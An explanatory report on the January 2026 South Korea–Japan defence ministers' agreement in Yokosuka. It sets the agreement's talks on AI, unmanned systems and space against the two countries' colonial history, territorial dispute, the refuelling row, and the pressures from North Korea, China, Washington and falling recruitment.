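# The South Korea–Japan defence agreement of January 2026 on AI and unmanned systems

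## How did South Korea and Japan come to cooperate on defence?

On 30 January 2026 the defence ministers of South Korea and Japan, Ahn Gyu-back and Shinjiro Koizumi, met in Yokosuka, a Japanese port where the US Seventh Fleet is based. They agreed to meet every year, to resume a joint naval search-and-rescue drill, and to have their ministries discuss cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), unmanned systems and space. The two countries are neighbouring democracies within range of North Korean missiles, but they have worked together on defence only intermittently. Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945, and the two governments still disagree about whether that rule was legal, what Japan owes for it, and who owns a group of islets in the sea between them.

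### Unmanned, autonomous and armed

Reuters (2026), citing a South Korean statement about the meeting, described a plan to cooperate on AI and "unmanned weapon systems". The phrase combines several things that are better treated separately.

An unmanned system is a vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. A person may steer it remotely, or its own software may steer it. For example, a small quadcopter that an infantry platoon uses to look over the next hill is unmanned, but it is neither autonomous nor armed, because a soldier controls it throughout and it carries only a camera. If the soldier hangs a grenade under it, it becomes a weapon, but it is still not autonomous as long as the soldier picks the target and releases the grenade.

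An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. For decades, many warships have carried rapid-fire guns that, in automatic mode, find incoming missiles by radar and shoot at them, because a human gunner would be too slow. These ships have full crews, so a weapon can be autonomous without being part of an unmanned vehicle.

Military AI is the broadest of these terms. It covers any use by armed forces of software for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as recognising objects or planning supplies. A common example is a program that marks probable vehicles in aerial photographs for an analyst to check. This program does not control any vehicle or weapon, but a single machine can fall under all of these terms, as an attack drone does if it uses image recognition to find and strike its own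 targets.

### Two allies of the United States, but not of each other

The United States has separate defence treaties with South Korea and Japan. Snyder, in *Why the Japan-South Korea Dispute Just Got Worse*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this structure the backbone of US-led security in Northeast Asia. South Korea and Japan have no such treaty with each other, so Japan would have no treaty duty to fight if North Korea attacked the South. Japan would still be involved in such a war. Aoki (2021), in *Takeaways from a Time of Increased Friction*, a study of the two countries' defence ties, points out that US forces based in Japan would respond and that American reinforcements would probably pass through the country.

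South Korea's Ministry of National Defense runs a conventional army, navy and air force, whose main task is to deter North Korea. Japan's Ministry of Defense, which was an agency until 2007, runs the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), whose naval branch is the Maritime Self-Defense Force (MSDF). The SDF's name reflects a legal limit. In Article 9 of the 1947 constitution, the Japanese people renounce war and the use of force to settle international disputes. The article also rules out land, sea and air forces, but Japanese governments have long read it as allowing the minimum force needed to defend Japan. Since legislation of 2015, the SDF may also fight when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival. A promise to defend South Korea in all circumstances would exceed these limits, but a rescue drill is well within them.

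### Colonial rule and the settlement of 1965

During the colonial period and the Second World War, Japan conscripted Korean labourers and forced Korean women into sexual slavery for its troops. Both countries have long officially called these women "comfort women". Aoki writes that South Koreans remain particularly suspicious of anything the SDF does because the Japanese military had a central part in colonising Korea. In 2013 South Korean peacekeepers in South Sudan ran short of ammunition, and Japan supplied 10,000 rounds through the United Nations. South Korea returned the rounds because of heavy public criticism at home.

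The two states established diplomatic relations only in 1965, twenty years after colonial rule ended, and did so by leaving the hardest points vague. Under Article II of the *Treaty on Basic Relations between Japan and the Republic of Korea* (1965), in "The World and Japan" Database, the treaties that Korea and Japan had concluded up to August 1910 are "already null and void". The word "already" allows Japan to hold that the annexation was valid when it happened and lapsed later, and South Korea to hold that it was never valid. South Korea's foreign ministry repeated in 2024 that the annexation was illegal and "fundamentally null and void", according to Daum's *Foreign Ministry reconfirms illegality of Japan's 1910 annexation of Korea*.

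In a companion text, the *Agreement on the Settlement of Problems Concerning Property and Claims* (1965), Japan undertook to provide goods and services worth $300 million as grants and another $200 million in low-interest loans over ten years. In return, the parties confirmed that claims between the two countries and their nationals were "settled completely and finally". Japan described the money as economic cooperation, not reparations. East Asia Forum's *A new chapter for Tokyo–Seoul relations 50 years on* (2015) attributes later claims to the lack of compensation for individuals. Half a century after the agreement, this lack of compensation directly damaged defence ties.

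### Dokdo, or Takeshima

The 1965 negotiators also shelved the question of the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. South Korea has controlled them since the end of colonial rule. They are mostly bare rock and have around 40 inhabitants, most of them police officers, according to Shephard Media's *South Korea holds war games to defend against Japan*.

Neither government has left itself much room to compromise over the islets that Japan calls Takeshima and South Korea calls Dokdo. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Japan’s Consistent Position on the Territorial Sovereignty over Takeshima*, calls them "indisputably an inherent territory of Japan" and the South Korean presence an illegal occupation. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Korean Government’s Basic Position on Dokdo*, denies that a dispute exists, so in its view there is nothing to negotiate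 or take to court. Japan proposed taking the matter to the International Court of Justice in 1954, 1962 and 2012, and South Korea refused each time, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Japan made proposals to refer the issue to the ICJ*.

The territorial dispute also involves the two militaries. South Korean forces have rehearsed defending the islets since 1986, and Japan protests when they do, though nobody seriously expects it to attack. The South Korean navy still holds these drills, even though relations have improved in recent years and it is to practise rescues with the MSDF. In August 2026, half a year after the Yokosuka meeting, it held another, the third under the current president. The drill came days after Japan had restated its claim in a defence white paper, according to The Korea Times' *Korea stages defense drills near Dokdo for 1st time this year* (2026). A senior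 Japanese diplomat lodged a strong protest with the South Korean embassy in Tokyo, as Jiji Press reported in *S. Korea Conducts Defense Drill for Japan-Claimed Islands*.

### A slow start, 1979–2017

Fourteen years after the two countries normalised relations, the head of Japan's Defense Agency travelled to South Korea in the first high-level defence visit between them. In 1990 the two navies took part together for the first time in RIMPAC, a large US-led exercise in the Pacific, which caused some unease among the South Korean public. The defence ministers have met regularly since 1994, according to the *2018 Defense White Paper* of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, and the joint search-and-rescue drill began in 1999.

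In 2009 the ministers signed a letter of intent covering visits by officials, ships and aircraft, exchanges between defence institutes and regular rescue exercises. Jung (2009), in *S. Korea, Japan Sign Defense Pact*, reported it as the first formal military pact between the two countries. Aoki instead gives that status to GSOMIA, the 2016 agreement on protecting shared military secrets. Aoki's view is more useful because GSOMIA created a channel for intelligence, whereas the letter planned contacts between the two sides.

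The threat from North Korea did much to push South Korea and Japan to cooperate. The three-way exercises with the United States began in 2012 and became more frequent as North Korea tested more missiles with longer ranges. But even in 2017, when North Korea launched missiles able to reach the US mainland, the old quarrel between South Korea and Japan limited what their militaries could do together in public. When American aircraft flew over the Korean peninsula that year as a show of force, South Korean and Japanese fighters escorted them separately. According to Aoki, the two governments could not agree to let their aircraft appear in the same photograph.

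### The collapse of 2018–2019

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese company to compensate Koreans whom it had forced to work in its factories during the war. The court found that the 1965 agreement did not extinguish the right of individuals to seek compensation. Japan replied that the agreement had settled all such claims, while President Moon Jae-in said his government had to respect the judgment. Lee and Oba (2019), in *Hitting an All-Time Low*, cite a newspaper poll from that December in which 86% of Japanese respondents thought the claims had been settled, so neither government had much reason at home to give way.

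The quarrel then spread to the armed forces. That October the South Korean navy asked the MSDF not to fly its ensign, the Rising Sun flag also flown by the imperial navy, at a fleet review in South Korea. Japan stayed away. In December Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its targeting radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft, which South Korea denied. The two sides suspended senior-level defence exchanges for the first half of 2019. South Korea's defence ministry removed a line about the two countries' shared values from its white paper.

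The dispute spread to trade in July 2019, when Japan restricted exports of materials that South Korean firms need to make semiconductors and moved to remove South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. South Korea gave notice that it would leave GSOMIA, the two countries' military intelligence-sharing agreement. It reversed that decision in November, largely under American pressure, shortly before the withdrawal was to take effect.

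Some cooperation continued. Port calls and cadet visits, the routine contacts that had survived earlier disputes, ended, but that same year both countries joined Pacific Vanguard, a new naval exercise with the United States and Australia. Aoki's record of activities from 2015 to 2021 shows that the two countries repeatedly cut bilateral activities when relations soured but continued much of what they did in larger groups. Her list is based on official documents and press reports, so it will have missed some quiet contacts, but the contrast is too large to be explained by those gaps.

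### Repair and Camp David

Relations began to recover on 6 March 2023, when the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who had taken office the year before, announced that a South Korean foundation would pay the forced-labour plaintiffs in place of the Japanese companies. Ten days later Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. They agreed to resume regular visits between leaders after a lapse of about a decade, as Lee and Lim (2023) describe in *The Return of Shuttle Diplomacy*. Yoon also announced the full restoration of GSOMIA, according to The Korea Times (2023), and Japan lifted its export controls. Lim (2024) counts seven meetings between the two leaders in 2023. But many South Koreans felt that Yoon had made a concession and Japan had not reciprocated. This resentment remained two years later, according to Manila Bulletin's *Japan and South Korea mark 60 years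 of ties despite lingering tension* (2025).

On 18 August 2023 US President Joe Biden received Yoon and Kishida at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. The three promised to consult one another quickly about threats that affected them all. The White House's *Commitment to Consult* (2023) explicitly creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and it leaves the separate US treaties with South Korea and Japan as they were. The text therefore does not support the claim by a spokesman for South Korea's Democratic Party, then in opposition, that the pledge amounted to "a de facto military alliance" (quoted by the Asan Forum). CSDS (2024), a Brussels research centre, classes the result as a consultation pact, which binds its members less than a promise to defend each other.

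In their *Joint Statement by President Biden, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea* (2023), Biden, Yoon and Kishida announced yearly meetings of their defence ministers, annual exercises across several domains (such as sea, air and cyber) and real-time sharing of data on North Korean missile launches. The statement mentions AI under economic and technological cooperation and in a passage on international governance, but not among the military plans.

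Much of the planned military cooperation went ahead. The missile-warning link was running by January 2024, through a common platform at the US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii. The first of the new exercises, Freedom Edge, took place on 27–29 June 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *First Execution of Multi-Domain Japan* (2024). A second followed that November under a security cooperation framework that the three defence ministers had signed, according to Seawaves' *Second Japan-US-ROK Joint Exercise Freedom Edge* (2024).

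Chatham House's *Box 1. A guide to the Camp David agreement of August 2023* explains that the format was new because in some earlier "trilateral" drills the United States had in effect exercised with each ally separately, in the same place at the same time. According to the guide, the three militaries held table-top exercises but did no joint planning for a war, and a proposed crisis hotline between foreign ministries or national security offices failed because of a lack of money and slow bureaucracy.

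Direct ties between the two defence ministries recovered more slowly. In June 2024 the two ministers agreed on annual talks between their deputies, renewed exchanges between senior officers, and communication procedures for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Joint Press Statement by Minister of Defense of Japan* (2024). South Korea's minister went to Japan the following month, the first such visit in 15 years. Japan's defence minister considered visiting Seoul by the end of the year, but Yoon's brief declaration of martial law in December 2024 threw South Korean politics into turmoil and delayed the trip, according to The Nation's *Japan, S. Korea defense ministers agree to boost communication*. The visit took place in September 2025.

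### New leaders

Yoon lost office over his declaration of martial law, and Lee Jae Myung of the Democratic Party succeeded him in June 2025. Tokyo had reason to worry, because Lee had led the party when its spokesman attacked the Camp David pledge and had long accused Japan of hurting cooperation by clinging to its imperialist past. But he had also argued for a pragmatic foreign policy, and in office he kept the closer ties Yoon had built. The third Freedom Edge exercise, in September 2025, was the first under both Lee and US President Donald Trump, according to Gulf Times' *S Korea, US, Japan launch Freedom Edge exercise*.

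Sanae Takaichi, a conservative from the Liberal Democratic Party, became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. That December she told a parliamentary committee that the disputed islets were Japan's "inherent territory" and that her government would work to strengthen its position at home and abroad, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The territorial claim was already Japanese policy, but a senior official in Lee's office dismissed her remarks the same day and promised a firm response. The two countries' defence ministers met in Yokosuka about seven weeks later.

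## What did the two ministers agree in Yokosuka?

In Yokosuka, the ministers revived a programme covering AI, unmanned systems and space that their ministries had outlined in Seoul in September 2025. The programme had stalled in November, when Japan refused to refuel South Korean display jets. The ministers met two days after Japan refuelled the jets.

### The Seoul statement of September 2025

On 8 September 2025 Ahn received Koizumi's predecessor, Gen Nakatani, in Seoul. It was the first visit to South Korea by a Japanese defence minister in ten years. The occasion was the Seoul Defense Dialogue, a security conference, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Defense Ministers*. The two men talked for 40 minutes and then issued a joint press statement. Such statements record what ministers intend and are not legally binding.

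According to the Japanese text, *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025), the ministers agreed to step up mutual visits, regular consultations and personnel exchanges. They promised to keep working with the United States against North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, and stressed the need to respond together to the growing military ties between North Korea and Russia. In the final sentence, they said they would explore the possibility of cooperation in advanced fields such as AI, unmanned systems and space.

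Nakatani gave reporters the same account that afternoon, saying he and Ahn had agreed on "exploring possible cooperation" in these fields (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Monday, September 8, 2025*, 2025). This is a very weak promise, because a ministry can explore a possibility without meeting anyone, and nobody could later show that it had failed to.

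In the statement's most specific item, the ministers welcomed a South Korean military band's participation in the SDF's music festival in Tokyo that November. It would be the first time in ten years that one had played there.

Koizumi took over from Nakatani when Takaichi formed her government in October. On 1 November he met Ahn in Malaysia during a conference of defence ministers from Southeast Asia and its partner countries. They agreed to carry out the September items steadily, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2025). The ministry's summary highlights regular consultations and personnel exchanges but does not mention AI.

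### The refuelling dispute

By then the two governments were already heading for a dispute over an air show. The Black Eagles, the South Korean air force's aerobatic team, planned to perform in Dubai in the second half of November. Their T-50B jets cannot fly that far without refuelling. The team had refuelled in Taiwan on the way to earlier shows abroad, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, S. Korea Mulling Regular Aircraft Refueling Support* (2026). This time South Korea asked Japan to let the jets refuel at Naha, an air base on Okinawa. No South Korean military aircraft had ever refuelled at an SDF base, but Japan was at first inclined to agree, Asia Business Daily reported, citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun.

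Japan then learned that some of the team's jets had trained near the disputed islets of Dokdo, or Takeshima, on 28 October. According to Ryall's *Refuel row*, Takaichi heard of the flight shortly before her first meeting with Lee, and her government withdrew the offer. South Korea treats a flight there as routine training, but for Japan, refuelling the same aircraft a few days later would have meant helping a unit that had just flown around land Japan claims.

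The Black Eagles withdrew from the Dubai show, as FlightGlobal's *Black Eagles to miss Dubai air show after Japan blocks refuelling stop* records. South Korea then kept its military band at home, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Refuses Refueling for Black Eagles, Citing "Flight Near Dokdo"*, so the one specific exchange in the September statement never took place. South Korea also told Japan that its navy would not join a search-and-rescue drill the two navies had planned for November.

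Both governments tried to limit the damage. Koizumi said of the band's absence, "This will not create distance", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls out of joint search and rescue exercise* (2025). A South Korean official hoped that the cancelled drill would be the end of the matter, and a senior Japanese defence official expected the two sides to find a new date for it. An SDF official guessed that the South Korean military had to consider public opinion at home. Japan faced the same pressure, as Ryall reports that news of the flight caused nationalist anger there.

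The quarrel lasted less than two months. A phone call between Ahn and Koizumi on 26 December cleared the way for a new refuelling plan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Japan Resume Naval Search and Rescue Exercise After 9 Years*. Lee and Takaichi met in Nara, Japan, in January and reaffirmed the importance of security cooperation. On 22 January 2026, Jiji Press reported in *Japanese, S. Korean Defense Ministers May Meet on Jan. 30* that the two defence ministers were expected to discuss restarting the exchanges that had stalled in November.

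The Black Eagles had meanwhile agreed to perform at a defence exhibition in Saudi Arabia. South Korea again asked Japan for a refuelling stop, mainly because of the jets' limited range, according to the news report *Japan to Refuel S. Korean Air Force Jets at Naha Air Base*. On 28 January nine T-50Bs and a C-130J transport aircraft landed at Naha. Japan's Air Self-Defense Force refuelled them, and the South Korean pilots met members of its display team, Blue Impulse. The head of the force confirmed at a press conference on 10 February that it had never before refuelled South Korean military aircraft, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *空幕長記者会見* (2026).

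Japan's air staff had announced the visit cautiously. Its notice, *Unit-to-unit exchange with the Republic of Korea Air Force* (Ministry of Defense, 2026), listed the aircraft and ruled out a flying display, but did not mention the refuelling. The settlement left both territorial claims unchanged, so another flight near the islets could put a later refuelling stop in doubt. Even so, by June 2026 the two ministries were considering making such refuelling a regular arrangement, according to Jiji Press.

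### The agreement of 30 January, item by item

On the morning of 30 January Ahn toured the US aircraft carrier George Washington. He then met Koizumi at the Maritime Self-Defense Force's base in Yokosuka, Koizumi's home town. "We opened the door for a new level of defence exchanges", Koizumi said at the start of the meeting, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan and South Korea upgrade defence pact*. Afterwards the two played table tennis.

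The result of the meeting was another joint press statement, six short paragraphs long. Its Japanese text is Japan's Ministry of Defense's *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (2026).

**Visits and meetings.** The ministers agreed to visit each other's countries and hold a ministerial meeting every year, and to improve communication between their ministries. In September, Ahn and Nakatani had wanted more visits but had not said how often. Yearly visits in both directions would be a considerable change. Koizumi pointed out in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Sunday, June 28, 2026* (2026) that the defence ministers had exchanged visits within a single year only twice before, most recently 23 years earlier. He was speaking on his own visit to South Korea, less than five months after the Yokosuka meeting, so the ministers kept this promise in its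 first year. A fixed schedule also makes a cancellation more noticeable, which gives the ministers a reason to keep meeting during a quarrel, though it cannot force them to.

**Exchanges of personnel and units.** The ministers confirmed that they would increase contacts between the SDF and the South Korean military to build understanding and trust. This time they welcomed only exchanges that had already taken place. Students from the Japanese army's officer candidate school had met students from the Korea Army Academy at Yeongcheon that month, and the Black Eagles had visited Naha. The passage on Naha covers the stop and the meeting with Blue Impulse, but again doesn't mention fuel.

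These contacts were still limited, as the head of the Air Self-Defense Force made clear at his February press conference. He had one more exchange planned, in which the two countries' C-130 crews would inspect each other's aircraft when the Black Eagles stopped at Naha on their way home. He had no plans for an exercise between the two air forces alone, although they regularly train together with the United States. Asked why, he said exchanges could eventually lead to joint exercises, but the relationship had not yet reached that stage.

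The ministers agreed that the South Korean navy and the MSDF would hold SAREX, a search-and-rescue exercise. The two navies had held it ten times between 1999 and 2017, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military. The January statement describes the drill as humanitarian and sets no date. The drill was not in the September statement, but the ministers were restoring an exercise that South Korea had cancelled in November.

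**North Korea.** The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula and to a permanent peace there. The mention of permanent peace was new, but the wording was otherwise milder than in September, when Ahn and Nakatani had named North Korea's nuclear and missile threats and its military cooperation with Russia. Neither phrase appears in the January text. However, Koizumi told reporters that he and Ahn had exchanged views on North Korea, and Jiji Press' *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Agree on Mutual Visits* (2026) reported that they had vowed to promote three-way cooperation against North Korea's weapons programmes.

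**Trilateral cooperation.** The ministers agreed to continue cooperating with each other and with the United States, but announced no new trilateral activity. Nakatani had been more specific in September, when he told reporters that the trilateral cooperation consisted of the Freedom Edge exercises and the real-time sharing of missile-warning data. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defence for policy, visited both countries in the week of the meeting, according to ANI's *S Korea, Japan defence ministers hold talks* (2026).

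The ministers did not name China in the joint statement either, although the South China Morning Post's headline presented the agreement as a way "to counter China and North Korea". They referred only to an increasingly severe security environment, so each government can describe the agreement at home as a response to whichever threat worries it most.

### What the ministers promised on AI

The sixth and last paragraph of the January statement is a single sentence about technology. In it, the ministers confirmed that their ministries would hold discussions to explore cooperation in advanced science and technology, such as AI, unmanned systems and space. Their stated aim was to develop defence relations in a "future-oriented" and mutually beneficial way. In diplomacy between the two countries, "future-oriented" usually means cooperating without first settling disputes about the past.

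Koizumi gave much the same account, telling reporters that discussions would take place "to explore cooperation" in these fields, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January 30, 2026* (2026). Stars and Stripes, drawing on the joint statement and Koizumi's remarks, also reported an agreement to discuss cooperation.

Other reports described something larger. Reuters cited South Korea's defence ministry for a plan that included weapons, in a dispatch by Kim (2026), *South Korea, Japan defence ministers agree to upgrade cooperation*. South China Morning Post took its article from the Japanese news agency Kyodo and ran it under a headline about a "defence pact", with a line below announcing joint development. South Korea and Japan have no mutual defence treaty that they could upgrade. The different wordings would commit the two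 governments to very different things:

| Version | Wording on AI and unmanned systems | What it would commit the governments to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, September 2025 | Explore the possibility of cooperation | Keeping the idea under consideration |
| Joint statement, January 2026 | Hold discussions between the defence ministries to explore cooperation | Talks between officials, with no particular result |
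| Reuters report by Kim | "plan to work together in incorporating artificial intelligence and unmanned weapon systems" | Joint work on bringing these technologies, including weapons, into use |
| South China Morning Post | "joint AI, space, and drone development" | Designing equipment together and sharing the cost |

The joint statements are the best evidence of what the governments accepted, because the ministers issued them together. The Japanese text of the January statement uses *mujin shisutemu*, "unmanned systems", and does not contain the word "weapon". Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, also uses "unmanned systems" in its English report on the joint release. Reuters attributed its wording to South Korea's ministry, so "weapon" may come from a separate announcement in Seoul or from the translation into English. The word was probably never part of the agreed text.

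The talks could still cover weapons, even though the word is absent. Officials could discuss armed drones as unmanned systems, or they could discuss only unmanned boats that search for survivors. The ministers left that choice open, whereas Reuters' phrase suggests that they had already made it.

The choice of verb reveals little about how firmly each government meant its promise. In the Japanese text, the ministers "agreed" on yearly visits and the drill but only "confirmed" the technology talks. The versions from the South Korean side use different verbs. In the release that ANI quotes from Yonhap, a South Korean news agency, the ministers "concurred" on exchanges of personnel and units, where the Japanese text has "confirmed". Asia Business Daily reports that they agreed to start the technology talks.

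The ministers' January promise was a small but real advance on their September one. In September they agreed to explore a possibility, which did not require anyone to do anything in particular. In January they gave their ministries the task of holding talks, so an outsider could later check whether the talks had happened. In late June, Ahn and Koizumi noted in the statement from their meeting in Seoul that month, Japan's Ministry of Defense's *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (2026), that the ministries had held discussions on AI. But officials who met to explore cooperation would have kept the January promise even if they concluded that there was nothing useful to do together.

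### No project, budget or deadline

The January statement does not name any system that the two countries would develop, buy or test together. The ministers committed no money to the talks and set no deadline for the first session or for a result. They did not specify which officials would take part, how senior they would be or how often they would meet, although they did set a frequency for the ministerial visits they promised.

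The ministers also did not conclude a treaty or announce negotiations on one. They did not provide for exchanging data, software or equipment, and gave no role to companies or research institutes. A South Korean drone manufacturer or a Japanese software firm could not have used the statement as permission to share anything with a partner in the other country.

Japan's defence ministers name projects when they have them. In August 2025, Nakatani met his British counterpart, John Healey, in Tokyo. The Japanese summary of the meeting, reproduced in J-Defense's *中谷防衛大臣が英国防大臣と防衛相会談を実施、共同声明を発表* (2025), lists cooperation on "defence equipment and technology", including GCAP, the fighter aircraft that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy. The Japanese government normally uses that term for developing or trading military goods with a partner. Ahn and Koizumi instead wrote of "advanced science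 and technology", a looser phrase that could cover anything from a seminar to a shared research programme.

The comparison with Britain makes the headline about joint drone development hard to defend, although it is an imperfect comparison because the fighter programme was already under way when Nakatani and Healey met, whereas South Korea and Japan were only arranging to talk. If the ministers had agreed on a joint drone programme, they would have had good reason to name it, since both were presenting the meeting as a success. According to a ministry message quoted by Stars and Stripes, Ahn was encouraged that the two sides had resolved their difficulties through active communication. He presumably meant those of November, and having moved past them was the ministers' most tangible achievement in January.

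## Why did both governments want closer defence ties?

Both governments had more specific reasons than the severe security environment their ministers cited. North Korea threatens both countries, and both militaries are running short of recruits. The United States, their ally, wants them to spend more on defence and has given them reason to doubt its support. China is a much stronger reason for Japan than for South Korea, which has tried to stay out of the dispute between Tokyo and Beijing.

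### North Korea's missiles

North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests. It can probably mount a nuclear warhead on ballistic missiles that reach all of Japan, according to *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026), a digest of the Japanese Ministry of Defense's annual white paper. Some of its newer missiles change course in flight, which makes it harder to predict where to intercept them.

South Korea also faces large numbers of shorter-range weapons. In February 2026 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, showed off 50 launchers that can fire 600 mm rockets and short-range ballistic missiles. He claimed that the system used AI to improve its accuracy and could carry a nuclear warhead. The claim about AI is hard to check, and Kim had good reason to exaggerate. The *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026*, from the American research group ISW, interprets the launchers as part of an effort to get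 through South Korea's missile defences.

Cooperation helps the two countries track North Korean missiles because South Korean radars are closer to the launch sites, while Japanese radars and ships are better placed to follow a missile as it comes down over the sea. On 12 August 2026, for example, North Korea fired a missile that flew about 700 km north-east from its east coast. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026) describes that launch and another launch six days earlier as a probable protest against cooperation among South Korea, Japan and the United States.

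### What North Korea gains from Russia

North Korea supplied Russia with munitions for its war against Ukraine, then sent combat troops to Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukrainian forces had entered. *All the Way With Moscow* (Lim and Lee, 2026) cites an estimate that about 16,000 North Koreans stayed there after the Ukrainians withdrew, guarding the border and clearing mines. Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky said in August 2026 that up to 50,000 more might follow, but Lim and Lee found no corroboration of a large movement. In return for its help, they argue, North Korea wants advanced technology and a lasting place in Russia's defence supply chains.

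The troops are also learning about drones. The commander of the US Eighth Army, the American ground force in South Korea, told Axios that they are "bringing experience back" (quoted in Political Wire's *North Koreans Gaining ‘Experience’ in Ukraine War*, 2026). *North Korea’s Irregular Warfare After Ukraine* (Ponomarenko, 2026) gives the most detailed account, describing special forces preparing to use drones to scout infiltration routes, and then for reconnaissance and sabotage behind enemy lines. They also learned better camouflage in Kursk.

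How much of this would work in Korea is uncertain. As Ponomarenko points out, South Korea watches its border with dense sensors and keeps reserves trained to hunt infiltrators, and North Korea would still have to get its men and weapons across. Drones would probably do more to make a team dangerous after it crossed than to help it cross. That danger mainly threatens South Korea, because Japan has no land border with the North. Japan has more to fear from better North Korean missiles, and ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 11, 2026* (2026) suggests that the North may improve them by copying techniques from Russia's long-range strikes on Ukraine.

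North Korea is also buying and building unmanned systems. At a party congress in February 2026, it set goals for developing them alongside its nuclear goals. According to *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), a June briefing by Japan's Ministry of Defense, it has also put more emphasis on loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. South Korea and Japan therefore need defences against cheap drones as well as drones of their own.

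### China, Taiwan and the bomber flights

On 7 November 2025 Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and so allow the SDF to fight. No sitting prime minister had described such a case before, as Johnson and Yoshida report in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (2026). China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan is only about 120 km from the nearest Japanese island, and more than 99% of Japan's trade travels by sea.

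China responded mainly with economic pressure. It stopped buying Japanese seafood, warned its tourists not to visit Japan, and restricted exports of rare earths and of goods with military uses. Japan received 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound, in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. A year after Takaichi's remarks, China's foreign ministry still insisted that Japan correct them, according to Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026). That November she attended a regional summit in China but had no formal talks with President Xi Jinping, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*.

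Military incidents added to the tension. In December 2025 a Chinese fighter intermittently aimed its radar at an SDF aircraft for about half an hour. Japan's Ministry of Defense calls China the greatest strategic challenge Japan has faced, and considers China's repeated joint bomber flights with Russia a demonstration against Japan. One took place on 27 June 2026, while Koizumi was in South Korea. According to the ministry, he told reporters the next day that he and Ahn had promptly exchanged information about it. Such flights concern South Korea too, since several have entered the zone where it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves.

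Good relations with South Korea also help Japan diplomatically, even without joint military work. Experts cited in NTU's *Amid China-Japan Spat, Both Countries Court South Korea* say China has courted Seoul during its dispute with Japan, partly to isolate Tokyo. Kei Koga, a political scientist at the Singapore university, argues that China could more easily portray Japan as meddling in China's internal affairs if South Korea took China's side. Japan therefore benefits even if South Korea does no more than decline to side with China.

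South Korea's stake is less direct. Benoit Hardy-Chartrand, who studies East Asian geopolitics at Temple University in Tokyo, told the Taipei Times (2026) that China's export controls on Japan would affect South Korea as well. Seoul therefore has a reason to want the dispute to end, but not necessarily to help Japan win it.

### What Washington wants from its allies

In its National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the Trump administration put the defence of the US homeland first. It also said it would urge allies everywhere to spend 5% of GDP on security, with 3.5% going to their armed forces and 1.5% to related needs. In Asia, the strategy aims to deter China along the "first island chain", which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

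Both US allies are spending more on defence. Japan brought forward its target of 2% of GDP, and its defence budget for fiscal year 2026 exceeded 9 trillion yen for the first time. South Korea told Washington in November 2025 that it planned to reach 3.5%. It also wants to take over wartime command of its forces from the American general who would now exercise it, and is aiming for 2028, according to Choi (2026). A South Korean commander would then have more responsibility for coordinating with the American bases in Japan that reinforcements would depend on.

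The United States has long encouraged South Korea and Japan to work together. By January 2026, President Trump's threats over Greenland and the American attack on Venezuela had also raised fears in both countries that Washington was no longer committed to its East Asian allies, as Ryall reports in *Seoul, Tokyo watch US foreign policy twists with rising fear* (2026).

Japan plans to make its alliance with the United States more "indispensable" to Washington, according to the June briefing by Japan's Ministry of Defense. Closer ties with South Korea fit that plan because they show Washington that its allies are doing more for themselves. The ties would also be of some use if American support weakened, but they could not replace American protection, because neither country has nuclear weapons or has promised to defend the other.

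### Fewer young people to recruit

Both armed forces are short of people, and low birth rates will make the shortage worse. The South Korean troop numbers below come from a defence ministry report that the office of lawmaker Choo Mi-ae released in August 2025. The Japanese staffing figures come from Japan's defence ministry and are for the fiscal year that ended in March 2024. The estimates for the 2040s are calculated from the two countries' official birth counts and leave out deaths and migration.

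| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Conscripted men and volunteers | Volunteers only |
| Strength | 450,000, down from about 690,000 in the early 2000s | About 223,000, for 247,000 posts |
| Shortfall | 50,000 below what the ministry considers adequate | 9,959 recruits in a year, against a target of 19,598 |
| Young people available | 230,000 men aged 20 in 2025; fewer than 120,000 in 2043 | About 1.09 million people aged 18 in 2024; about 690,000 in 2042 |

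South Korea's force had shrunk by a fifth in six years. Conscription protects it from recruiting failures like Japan's, but falling births have left fewer men to draft. North Korea, with about half the South's population, has more than a million troops. Japan may still be able to attract a larger share of its young people with better pay, and it has revised the SDF's pay structure. Even so, its Ministry of Defense considers it unrealistic to keep the SDF at its current size in the medium to long term.

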